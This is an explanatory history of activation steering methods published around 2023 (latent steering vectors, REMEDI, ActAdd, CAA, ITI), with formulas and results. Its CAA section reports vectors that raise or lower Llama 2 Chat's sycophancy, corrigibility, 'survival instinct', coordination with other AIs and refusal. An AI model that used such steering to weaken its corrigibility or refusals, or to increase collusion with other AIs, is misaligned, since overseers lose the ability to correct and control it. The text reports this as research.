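# The near-simultaneous discovery of activation steering methods in 2023

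## What activation steering is and what was published in 2023

Activation steering is a way of controlling what a language model writes by changing its activations while it runs. A language model is a neural network that continues text. At each stage of its computation, it produces vectors, or long lists of numbers, that researchers call activations. To steer the model, a researcher adds another vector, called a steering vector, to some of these activations, without retraining the model. The steering vector pushes the text towards some property, such as a sentiment, a topic, or a habit like flattering the user.

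In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) told a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 that people should eat only dessert at every meal, and asked for its opinion. The reply called the plan a great idea when they added a vector for sycophancy, and warned about sugar, calories and fat when they subtracted the vector.

The technique is also commonly called "activation engineering". *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, uses the term "representation engineering", which it defines to include methods that alter a model's weights. At least six research groups published some version of the idea between March and December 2023, and a 2022 paper had partly anticipated them. The way these networks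 work helps explain how far the groups reached the idea independently and why it then spread so fast.

### How a transformer turns tokens into a prediction

Nearly all the models in this history are decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and Llama 2. Such a model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, each vector holds 1,600 numbers. The prompt "I love dogs" produces four vectors, one for each word and one for a marker at the start of the text.

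The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2-XL. Each layer has two parts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes the attention heads, which move information between token positions, from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The many attention heads in a layer work in parallel, and they let the vector at "dogs" take in information from the vector at "love". Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones.

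Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. Write h(ℓ) for the vector at some position after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for what the attention heads contribute there and m(ℓ) for what the MLP contributes. Then, leaving out a normalisation step,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each computation from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. Training also needs backward passes, which compute how to adjust the weights, the stored numbers that define what the layers compute. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations differ from one input to the next.

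Steering relies on the additions in that equation. A vector added to the residual stream after layer 6 remains part of the sum that layer 7 and every later layer receive. Attention can also carry its effects to later positions.

The architecture does not guarantee that a model will produce sensible text after its activations are changed by adding a vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, consider it a finding in itself that GPT-2 can still do so, since its training never included such additions. The usual explanation is that a model represents many concepts as directions in the space of activations, so moving along a direction strengthens or weakens that concept. Wehner and colleagues describe the early steering work as resting on this assumption, and the success of steering is itself some of the evidence for it.

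### The general rule and what it leaves open

Most of the methods fit one line of algebra:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is an activation, v is the steering vector, α is a number that sets the strength, and h′ is what the rest of the network receives. A negative α pushes away from the property. *VISPA* (2026), a paper on steering models towards chosen human values, writes the rule in the same form and lists the remaining choices: how to estimate v, how large to make α, and which layers to change. Anyone applying the rule must also choose the token positions.

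The methods of 2022 and 2023 differ most in how they find v. Some researchers search for it by gradient descent. Others subtract the activations on one text from the activations on a contrasting text, or use a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) to find where in the network a property shows up.

Researchers usually find the best layer by trying them all. Turner and colleagues did so in GPT-2-XL with a vector for weddings, generating 200 completions at each setting. The vector already worked at the first layer, worked best at the sixth, and became less effective at later layers. At the sixth layer, it produced wedding-related words in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. Panickssery and colleagues found their strongest effects around layer 13 in the smaller Llama 2 chat model they tested, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter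 one. Another 2023 method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), shifts the outputs of selected attention heads instead of adding a vector to the residual stream.

The two methods use the same formula but intervene quite differently. Turner and colleagues add their vector at the beginning of the prompt, and attention spreads its effect to later positions. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every position after the prompt, so it acts directly on each token the model writes.

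Strength is the least settled choice. Turner and colleagues report typical values of α between 3 and 15; the dessert example used 2 and −2. The figures are not comparable, because the vectors they multiply have different lengths and so do the activations they join. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) spells out the difficulty: the length of the residual-stream vector varies with depth and between families of models, so a fixed α can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. To take invented numbers, a vector of length 10 is a 1% nudge to an activation of length 1,000 and a 50% shove to one of length 20. The paper's remedy is to scale v to length one, call the result v̂, and use

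h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. Now α is a fraction of whatever is already there and means the same thing at every layer.

The fraction still has to be chosen. With too much steering, the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens or produces much the same text whatever the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests finding the largest α that avoids this, then searching below it for the value that brings out the concept most without lowering quality too much. The same paper calls current practice largely heuristic. Practice was also heuristic in 2023, when Turner and colleagues chose both the layer and the coefficient by grid search, trying combinations and keeping the best.

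Prompting and fine-tuning are the familiar alternatives to steering. A prompt changes the input tokens, and fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Steering changes neither, and an operator can turn it on or off for each request. It still overlaps with prompting, because extra words in a prompt also act by changing downstream activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of activation steering in which the intervention differs from token to token. Most steering methods are cruder, since they act at a single position or apply the same coefficient at every position they touch.

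### Older ideas that the groups shared

Adding and subtracting meanings as vectors was an established idea by 2023. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that word2vec, a method for learning one vector per word, produces vectors whose sums and differences capture some relations of meaning. In the standard example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

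By 2016 researchers had applied this arithmetic to image generators, which build a picture from an internal code. They subtracted the average code for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones and called the result a smile vector. Adding more of it to the code of a neutral face produced a broader smile. This subtraction is a difference in means, which is also used in Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues. They average the differences over many pairs of prompts, which is equivalent to subtracting one average from the other.

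A third precedent involved language models directly. The Plug and Play Language Model, which Dathathri and colleagues presented in 2020, controls a frozen model using a separate classifier for each attribute, such as positive sentiment. During generation, the method uses the classifier's gradients to alter the model's activations so that the text will score higher on that attribute. Like activation steering, it changes activations and leaves the weights alone, but it requires a classifier and backward passes during generation.

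Turner and colleagues cite all of these as antecedents. The underlying ideas were public well before 2023, and anyone who worked on generative models had probably come across at least the word vectors. The remaining step was to try the arithmetic on the inner layers of a large language model and see whether its text stayed coherent.

### The works in order of date

Subramani, Suresh and Peters had already published much of this method in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, presented at a conference in Dublin in May 2022. They kept a language model frozen and searched for a vector that, when added to its hidden states, made it reproduce a given sentence almost perfectly. The results scored above 99 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text that runs to 100. They also did arithmetic with the vectors to turn negative reviews into positive ones and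 vice versa. The term "steering vector", the addition to hidden states and the vector arithmetic were therefore all published a year before the 2023 papers. The method's drawback was that each new vector needed its own search.

The first item of 2023, an online forum post titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes a small image-processing network that guides an agent, drawn as a mouse, through mazes towards cheese. When the researchers subtracted a "cheese vector" from the network's activations, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. They conjectured that a "niceness vector" might work similarly in a language model. Notes in the post are dated 4 and 9 March 2023, so it appeared no earlier than 9 March. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published the academic version under the same title on 12 October.

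Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, dealt with facts rather than goals. Their method, REMEDI, learns to translate a statement into a vector. Adding that vector to the model's representation of an entity makes the text that follows consistent with the statement. They submitted the paper on 3 April under another title, *Measuring and Manipulating Knowledge Representations*, which can confuse readers searching for it.

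Two bursts followed. In May and June came a second forum post, now on GPT-2-XL, and the ITI preprint by Kenneth Li and colleagues. October brought Representation Engineering (RepE), a broad programme by Zou and colleagues for reading and controlling concepts inside models. Later in the same month two groups posted closely similar work on how a model stores a task that it has picked up from examples in its prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, called the stored object a function vector; Hendel and colleagues called it a task vector. The function-vector paper has a conference date of 2024, but the preprint belongs to October 2023. (The Lis of the REMEDI, ITI and function-vector papers are three different people.)

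| Date | Work | Published by | Where the vector comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Latent steering vectors | Subramani and colleagues | Gradient descent towards a chosen sentence |
| March 2023 | Activation addition in a maze-solving network (forum post) | Turner's group | Activations with cheese minus activations without |
| 3 April 2023 | REMEDI | Hernandez, Li and Andreas | A learned map from statements to vectors |
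| 13 May 2023 | Activation addition in GPT-2-XL (forum post) | Turner's group | Difference between two prompts |
| 6 June 2023 | ITI | Kenneth Li and colleagues | True against false answers, in heads that probes select |
| 20 August 2023 | Activation Addition (ActAdd) preprint | Turner and colleagues | Difference between two prompts |
| 2 October 2023 | RepE | Zou and colleagues | Contrasting inputs, such as honest and dishonest ones |
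| Late October 2023 | Function vectors | Todd and colleagues | Outputs of a few attention heads on examples of a task |
| Late October 2023 | Task vectors | Hendel and colleagues | Activations on examples of a task |
| December 2023 | CAA | Panickssery and colleagues | Average difference over many prompt pairs |

The order depends on what counts as publication. ITI's preprint appeared about eleven weeks before ActAdd's, but activation addition in GPT-2-XL first appeared publicly 24 days before ITI. Counting only academic papers would also place the maze experiment in October, after RepE, although it was the first of these results to appear that year.

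The ten rows also represent fewer than ten separate discoveries. Alexander Turner took part in the maze work, the GPT-2-XL post, the ActAdd preprint and the CAA paper, and several of his co-authors appear more than once. Those four rows are better read as one line of research that continued through the year.

### What would make this a multiple discovery

Sociologists use the term "multiple discovery" for cases in which two or more people or groups make the same finding without knowing of each other's work. The classic catalogue is William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), which lists 148 inventions and discoveries with more than one independent author, including the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture contains the necessary elements, somebody is bound to combine them, and that often more than one person will. For activation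 steering, those elements would be word vectors, smile vectors and frozen language models.

Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He held that multiples are the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries appear to have a single author only because rivals dropped their own work when they heard the news. If he was right, counts based on published papers are too low. For example, they would miss a group that was halfway to activation steering in May 2023 and gave up after reading the forum post.

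The definition requires that the groups made the same finding and did not know of each other's work, though the second condition can be met to different degrees. Discoveries are strictly independent if neither group knew of the other's work before it had its own result. They are parallel if both groups had started before learning of the other's work, even if either then changed its experiments or rushed to publish. Follow-up work starts from the earlier result.

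CAA is clearly follow-up work, since Panickssery and colleagues present it as a relative of ActAdd that uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. Function vectors and task vectors may have been discovered entirely independently, since Todd and colleagues describe the work of Hendel and colleagues as a simultaneous, independent observation of the same thing. Parallel work is the hardest kind to recognise from outside, because a preprint shows when it was posted but seldom when the work began or what the researchers had already read.

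## Vectors found by optimisation and by subtracting prompts

Whether the 2023 groups made the same finding depends on what each did to a model. This section starts with the 2022 method because every later group could have read about it.

### A vector for each sentence

Subramani and colleagues suspected that a pretrained model already contains what it needs to write almost any English sentence, and that the right push on its hidden states would bring a chosen sentence out. To test this, they took a sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, froze the model's weights and looked for the vector z that makes the sentence as probable as possible:

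ẑ = argmax_z Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

Each term is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the next correct token, given the correct tokens before it and with z added to the model's activations. Language models are trained on nearly the same sum, but here only z changes and the weights stay fixed. The vector z has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), the only model steered.

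The search starts with a random vector and refines it by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each number would affect the total, then shifts all the numbers slightly to improve it. On each pass, the software adds the vector to the hidden states, runs the sentence through the model, measures how badly the model predicted the sentence, and runs a backward pass to update the vector. To check the result, the researchers gave the model only a start-of-sentence token and the finished vector, and took the most probable token at each step.

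They tried this on 64 sentences from each of four sources: film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia. The results depended heavily on where the vector was added. Adding it after the attention step in the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers gave a BLEU score of 100 when it was added at every position and 99.8 when it was added only at the first. Adding it to the input embeddings gave a score of 34. Adding it just before the model turns its activations into token probabilities gave a score under 7, probably because so little computation remains after that point. Turner's group later cited the better results in the middle layers and said they expected to see the same pattern again.

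The vector has enough room to store the sentence outright, since a passage of 128 words takes about 896 bytes as plain text and 768 numbers take 1,536 bytes at the precision the researchers assume. To test whether the vector simply stores the sentence, they repeated the search on sentences with the tokens shuffled and on strings of random tokens. Recovery was worse for the shuffled sentences and worst for the random strings, so it must rely partly on what the model knows about English. Storage still seems to matter a good deal, because the score fell to 83 when the researchers cut the vector to 384 numbers, and long sentences were affected most.

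The vectors also depended little on the random starting point. The search recovered 63 of the 64 book sentences from each of eight different starts. The eight vectors for a sentence lay close together, and their average reproduced the sentence almost as well as any one of them.

The part of the paper closest to the work of 2023 is the experiment on style. Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews from Yelp, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. To change the sentiment of a new review, they found that review's own vector and added a multiple of the difference:

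ẑ_target = z_source + λ(z̄_target − z̄_source)

This method takes a difference in means and was published a year and a half before CAA. It averages vectors found by gradient descent, whereas CAA averages activations that the model produces by itself.

With λ at 1.5, the model turned a complaint about bland desserts into praise for their taste. In the other direction, the model turned a sentence about excellent taste into a loop about bitter taste at the same strength, and wrote a clean negative version only at 2.0. Overall, the method did about as well as an autoencoder other researchers had trained for this task, and it remained competitive with only 10 examples per class. Systems built on unsupervised machine translation did much better, though they used far more data and a different test set.

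A vector of this kind gives very tight control over one piece of text but is much less useful for influencing what a model writes in general. The sentence has to exist before the search can start, so even the sentiment experiment rewrites a known review rather than continuing a user's prompt. Vectors picked at random usually don't produce full sentences either. Subramani and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each dimension of 4,000 of their vectors and drew 24 new ones from those curves. Five produced full sentences, and the other 19 produced single tokens or fragments.

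### Learning to turn facts into vectors

Hernandez, Li and Andreas also used gradient descent, but they ran it once for a whole class of edits. Their method, REMEDI, which they describe in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, changes the activation at a single token that names a person or thing:

z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

Here h_entity is the model's activation at the name, say "John", and h_attr is its average activation over the words of a fact, such as "plays the oboe". The method learns the matrix W and the vector b. Each training example pairs an opening ("John went to work at") and a fact with a fitting continuation ("the concert hall"). Gradient descent adjusts W and b until the edited activation makes that continuation likely. One extra term in the objective lowers the probability of the answer the model would otherwise have given, and another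 penalises changes to its predictions for the words in between. After training, W and b convert the average activation for a new fact into a vector without further optimisation.

The paper considers a simpler method, training a linear probe to detect the fact and using the probe's direction as the edit. It rejects this method because a model may encode information that a probe can detect but that doesn't affect its output. The same concern applies to ITI, which uses probes to choose its attention heads.

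The main tests used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The figures here come from the paper's 2024 revision. Given one sentence of a person's biography, GPT-J ranked the right occupation first out of 28 in 55% of cases. REMEDI raised this to 71%. When the prompt left out the biography, GPT-J's accuracy was 5%, and REMEDI raised it to 66% by supplying the biography through the edit alone.

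On CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false statements, the model rated the new fact as more likely than the old one 98.2% of the time with REMEDI, compared with 80.2% when the researchers put the statement in the prompt. REMEDI did not change the model's answers about similar entities, while ROME, a method that writes facts into the weights, changed about a fifth of them. REMEDI's edits did affect what the model generated about other attributes of the same entity. When the researchers edited GPT-J's activations to encode that Leonhard Euler worked in opera, the model described him as a composer born in Venice.

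REMEDI is closer than the 2022 method to what people now call steering, because it changes how the model continues a given text. However, it needs a training set, and each of the two main experiments used 5,000 examples with known target answers.

### Subtracting one prompt from another

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (the later title of the ActAdd preprint), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) compute a steering vector from two short prompts. Their method uses only forward passes and does not search for the vector by optimisation.

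1. Choose a prompt that expresses the wanted property and one that expresses its opposite or something neutral, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces on the right until both have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model on each prompt and save the residual stream just before some layer l, at every token position.
4. Subtract the second set of saved activations from the first, position by position.
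5. Multiply the result by a coefficient c.
6. Run the user's prompt as far as layer l, add the result to the first token positions, and let the forward pass finish.

The result is a short row of vectors, one for each position in the padded prompts. The authors call the whole row a steering vector.

They explain the arithmetic with a toy version of GPT-2-XL in which the residual stream at each position is one number instead of 1,600. The user's prompt is "I love dogs", the steering prompt is "wedding" with a space in front, the layer is 6 and the coefficient is 1.

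| Just before layer 6 | Start marker | I | love | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Saved from the "wedding" prompt | −10 | 36 | | |
| Sum passed to layer 6 | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

The remaining layers then run as usual on the numbers in the bottom row. A coefficient of 2 would have added −20 and 72 instead of −10 and 36. The method does not match words by meaning, so the wedding value is added at the position of "I", which has nothing to do with weddings.

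The toy example leaves out the subtraction. Both prompts begin with the same marker, which has the value −10 in both because a token can draw only on what comes before it. Subtracting any second prompt therefore cancels the −10, which leaves the user's marker unchanged and keeps only the difference between the words that follow.

Subtraction mattered a good deal in practice. With "Love" minus "Hate" at layer 6 and a coefficient of 5, GPT-2-XL completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love, where the unsteered model had written an insult. When the researchers subtracted only blank space from "Love", at layer 10 and a coefficient of 3, the model called the other person a jerk. A single prompt's activations contain much that is unrelated to love, such as the fact that a sentence has just begun, and subtracting a well-matched opposite presumably removes some of it.

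At the wedding vector's best layer, over 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word. This success rate does not measure the quality of the text.

Turner and colleagues tested for side effects with ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 sentences whose missing last word can be filled in from common knowledge (for instance, that a salad spinner removes water). The right word was among the model's top guesses about as often with the wedding vector as without it. The test covers only one topic vector and short factual completions, so it is weak evidence for the broader claim that steering leaves a model's abilities intact.

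The group used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, to test whether adding a vector has the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. Adding the wedding vector cut GPT-2-XL's perplexity on sentences about weddings to 0.875 of its normal level, and typing "weddings" in front of each sentence cut it to 0.890. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged, at 0.994 of its normal level, while the typed word raised it by 13%. This difference is evidence against the idea that the vector works as a hidden token. We can learn little about good prompting from the test, because nobody would steer a model by typing one stray word.

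The added vectors were also large. With a coefficient of 10, an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to, yet GPT-2-XL still wrote readable, angrier text. Random vectors as long as the unscaled anger vector changed the model's next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did but had no visible effect on topic or tone, so the anger vector's effect evidently depended on its direction.

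Some vectors failed. The group tried for about an hour to get GPT-2-XL to write French, without success. Subtracting "My name is" from "Je m'appelle" produced English sentences in which "appelle" meant a mare. A vector made from an instruction to scream after every mention of a goose produced gibberish. The method could often bring a topic or a mood into the text, but it could not make the model follow a rule, at least in GPT-2-XL.

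Unlike the 2022 work, ActAdd used no gradient descent, so it needed no target sentence or training set. This made experiments much faster, and most of the paper's example pairs took only minutes to find. A vector found by optimisation can in principle force the right output by a route the model never normally takes. ActAdd's vector comes from activations the model produced while processing ordinary words, so if it still works when added to an unrelated prompt, the model probably already uses something like that direction.

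### What the ActAdd paper claimed by October 2024

The August 2023 preprint relied almost entirely on experiments with GPT-2. Its original title described the method as steering "without optimization", and Turner and colleagues stressed that it needed no labelled data and that its overhead would not grow with model size. They acknowledged that GPT-2-XL was too weak to show any effect on reasoning and that users had to search for a prompt pair, layer and coefficient that worked. They left other models to future work.

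By October 2024, the revised paper made considerably larger claims for the same algorithm. It presents activation engineering as a way to bring out abilities that prompting does not reach, and claims state-of-the-art results in making text less toxic and in turning negative sentiment positive. The new experiments used two Meta models, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and LLaMA-3 with 8 billion.

On 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector lowered OPT's average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112. The best competing method reached 0.122. The vector also made OPT's text less fluent, raising the paper's disfluency measure from 8.9 to 13.8. LLaMA-3's toxicity score fell less, from 0.114 to 0.108, with almost no loss of fluency. When the models continued film reviews, the vector raised the share of negative reviews that turned positive by 21 percentage points for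 OPT and 25 for LLaMA-3. Another method was better at turning positive reviews negative, but its text was much less fluent. The authors left fine-tuning out of the comparison, saying they were interested in lighter methods.

The revision also reports that some results did not replicate on the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama. The love and praise vectors still worked, but the anger vector and one meant to stop the model talking about people getting hurt did not. The vector that had made GPT-2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also failed, and the steered Llama still placed it in Paris.

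The benchmark results used LLaMA-3, which did not exist until 2024, so they don't belong in the history of 2023. By August 2023, Turner's group had shown that a pair of prompts could steer GPT-2-XL, often strikingly but not very reliably.

### Averaging over hundreds of prompt pairs

Panickssery and colleagues, including Turner himself, developed CAA to address ActAdd's unreliability. They wrote that ActAdd did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts and had been tested only on GPT-2-XL. CAA kept the subtraction but used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one.

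Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers. One question, for example, asks the model whether it consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. Option A consents and option B refuses. The first prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, here a willingness to be corrected, and the second ends with the other letter. The researchers run both through the model, record the residual stream at the letter, and average the differences over the dataset D:

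v = (1/|D|) Σ [a_L(p, c₊) − a_L(p, c₋)]

Here a_L is the activation at layer L, p is the question, and c₊ and c₋ are the two letters. The two prompts are identical until the last token, so their earlier activations cancel when subtracted. This leaves one vector, rather than one per token position as in ActAdd, so the researchers can add it at every position after the user's prompt.

The activation at a single answer letter can be used to look for something like sycophancy because it seems to carry what the model is about to argue. In tests, the chat model usually went on to defend a letter it had been made to choose. The activation also carries the difference between the letters A and B, which is irrelevant to the behaviour. Averaging removes this difference only if the wanted answer is sometimes A and sometimes B.

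The number of pairs ranged from 290 for corrigibility (accepting correction or change by humans) to 1,000 for hallucination and sycophancy. Most of the questions came from evaluation sets that Anthropic had published, but GPT-4 wrote those for hallucination and refusal. The models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to follow instructions and behave safely. GPT-2-XL received no such training.

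The table gives two measures for each behaviour with the vector subtracted (−1), absent (0) and added (+1). The first is the average probability the 13B model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 held-out questions. The second is GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 10, of how strongly the 7B model showed the behaviour in free text.

| Behaviour | Choice, −1 | Choice, 0 | Choice, +1 | Free text, −1 | Free text, 0 | Free text, +1 |
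|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
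| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

(The label "survival instinct" is misleading. GPT-4's instructions were to give the highest rating to answers that accept being switched off.)

On the multiple-choice questions, adding the vector raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score for six of the seven behaviours, in some cases by a lot. For sycophancy, adding the vector slightly lowered the score. The free-text results matter more, because they show whether a vector built from single letters affects ordinary writing. Corrigibility and the preference for immediate reward responded strongly. Refusal hardly moved, and the model scored higher on coordination with other AIs when the researchers subtracted the vector than when they left the model alone. Panickssery and colleagues write that GPT-4's ratings rose and fell with the vector for all seven behaviours, which is a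 little more than these figures support. Larger multipliers made the text visibly worse, so the researchers could not simply strengthen the weak effects by increasing the multiplier.

CAA could also add to the effect of instructions. Telling the 13B model to be corrigible in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) raised its corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. For refusal, the instruction alone produced a score of 0.95, and adding the vector lowered it slightly.

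The comparison with fine-tuning is harder to interpret. For three of the seven behaviours, steering shifted free text further than fine-tuning alone in both directions. For sycophancy, the paper reports that the effect of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to free text, while the effect of CAA did. But the model fine-tuned to be sycophantic gave the sycophantic answer to only 44% of the held-out multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. That model had not learned the behaviour, and the paper says that the fine-tuning settings were not tuned.

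To check whether steering damaged general ability, they used 570 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rewritten to have two options each. The unsteered 13B model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. With a vector added or subtracted, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. They consider this no significant effect, which seems fair for most of the vectors. But subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average to 0.57, and because a model with no knowledge would score 0.5, this removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

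The paper appeared at the ACL conference in Bangkok in August 2024 and won an Outstanding Paper Award. The proceedings list its first author, Panickssery, as Nina Rimsky, and many later papers cite CAA under that name.

The researchers also computed vectors from the base version of Llama 2, which had not been through RLHF, and added them to the chat version. The vectors still changed the chat model's answers, most strongly between layers 10 and 15. Meta's safety training apparently left much of the model's internal representation of these behaviours unchanged.

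## Vectors found by probes and by principal components

Two other groups did more than Turner's or Panickssery's to find out how a model represents a property before trying to change it. Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard tested every attention head in a model for signs of truth and falsehood. Zou and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method for finding the direction in which data vary most.

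### What a model encodes and what it writes

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI, 2023), Li, Patel and colleagues report that a linear probe on the activations of LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model, could tell true answers from false ones about 83% of the time. When the model wrote its own answers, only about 30% were both true and informative. They concluded that the model has information about truth that its output doesn't reflect, and they designed ITI to make the output reflect more of it.

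The two percentages come from different tasks, so the gap is smaller than it looks. A probe judging finished answers can get about half of them right by guessing, but a model writing its own answers can't. Researchers get better evidence of unused information by shifting the activations and seeing how the answers change.

Both figures come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs. One question asks what shape medieval scholars thought the Earth was (they thought it was round). Each question comes with several true and several false answers, which Li and colleagues split into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false.

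### Choosing the heads

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. Each head produces a vector of 128 numbers, and a fixed matrix expands it to the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream. The researchers ran every question-answer pair through the model and saved the 128 numbers from each head at the last token of the answer. They then trained a separate probe for each head:

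p(true) = sigmoid(w · z)

Here z is the head's output, w is the list of weights the probe learns, and the sigmoid function maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training used four-fifths of the pairs, and testing used the rest.

Many heads did little better than guessing. The best one, in the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the test pairs correctly. Picking the highest of 1,024 scores always overstates accuracy a little, but the test set had more than a thousand pairs, so luck can explain only a few percentage points. The researchers also trained a second probe on the same head, with its weights forced to be perpendicular to the first probe's. It still did better than chance, so even within one head, the information about truth lies along more than one direction.

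ITI ranks the heads by probe accuracy and intervenes only on the top K. In the standard version, the steering direction for each selected head is a difference in means, from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. This direction worked better than the probe's own weights.

### The shift

Written out head by head, the attention term a(ℓ) in the residual-stream equation is

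a(ℓ) = Σᵢ Qᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the output of head i and Qᵢ is the matrix that expands it. ITI changes this to

a′(ℓ) = Σᵢ Qᵢ (zᵢ + α σᵢ θᵢ)

The vector θᵢ is the head's direction scaled to length one, or zero if the head is outside the top K. σᵢ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. The strength α therefore sets the size of the shift in standard deviations, so a head whose activations vary little gets a small shift. The software applies the same shift for every token the model generates.

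Li and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on K = 48 heads and a shift of α = 15 standard deviations for LLaMA-7B. A shift that large takes a head's output far outside its usual range. The model probably still works because the method changes fewer than 5% of the heads, and each head supplies only one term in a long sum.

IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a guide to the method in a steering software toolkit, contrasts these scattered heads with the single layer where ActAdd and CAA act. The difference looks smaller algebraically because Qᵢ and the shift are both fixed, so ITI adds a constant vector to the residual stream in each affected layer.

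### How far truthfulness improved

In the main test, the models wrote short answers to TruthfulQA questions. Two versions of GPT-3, which other researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose, scored the answers, one for truth and one for informativeness. The main measure is the product of the two scores. Alpaca and Vicuna, in the table below, are versions of LLaMA that academic groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Few-shot prompting means putting example questions with good answers before the real question.

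| Model | True and informative, without ITI | With ITI | True, without ITI | With ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% | 31.6% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompt | 49.5% | 51.4% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 55.6% | 88.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that ITI doubled Alpaca's score. The result for plain LLaMA-7B is more modest but in one way more impressive, because the intervention used only 5% of the questions, about 40. With the same number of questions, few-shot prompting scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for ITI. Adding ITI to the prompt raised the score by another two points.

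Some of the gain in truth came from answers that avoid the question. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, so a model that gave this reply every time would score 100% for truth. Dividing the headline score by the truth score gives the share of informative answers. With ITI, that share fell from about 97% to 89% for LLaMA-7B and from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna. Alpaca's share fell by less than two points, so evasive answers explain almost none of its improvement. The models more often decline to comment as α rises, and Li and colleagues describe choosing α as a trade-off between helpfulness and truth.

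ITI also made LLaMA-7B worse at predicting ordinary text. The model's average prediction loss on web pages rose from 2.16 to 2.48, an increase in perplexity of about 38%. Turner's wedding vector left perplexity on unrelated sentences almost unchanged, but it was a much smaller intervention on a different model.

All the scores in the table come from TruthfulQA, the benchmark used to find the directions, although the researchers kept the test questions separate. They also applied the directions unchanged to three other sets of questions, with the model choosing between given answers. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge. These gains are small, but a direction that captured only the style of TruthfulQA's answers would probably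 not have produced them.

Li and colleagues presented the work as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in December 2023.

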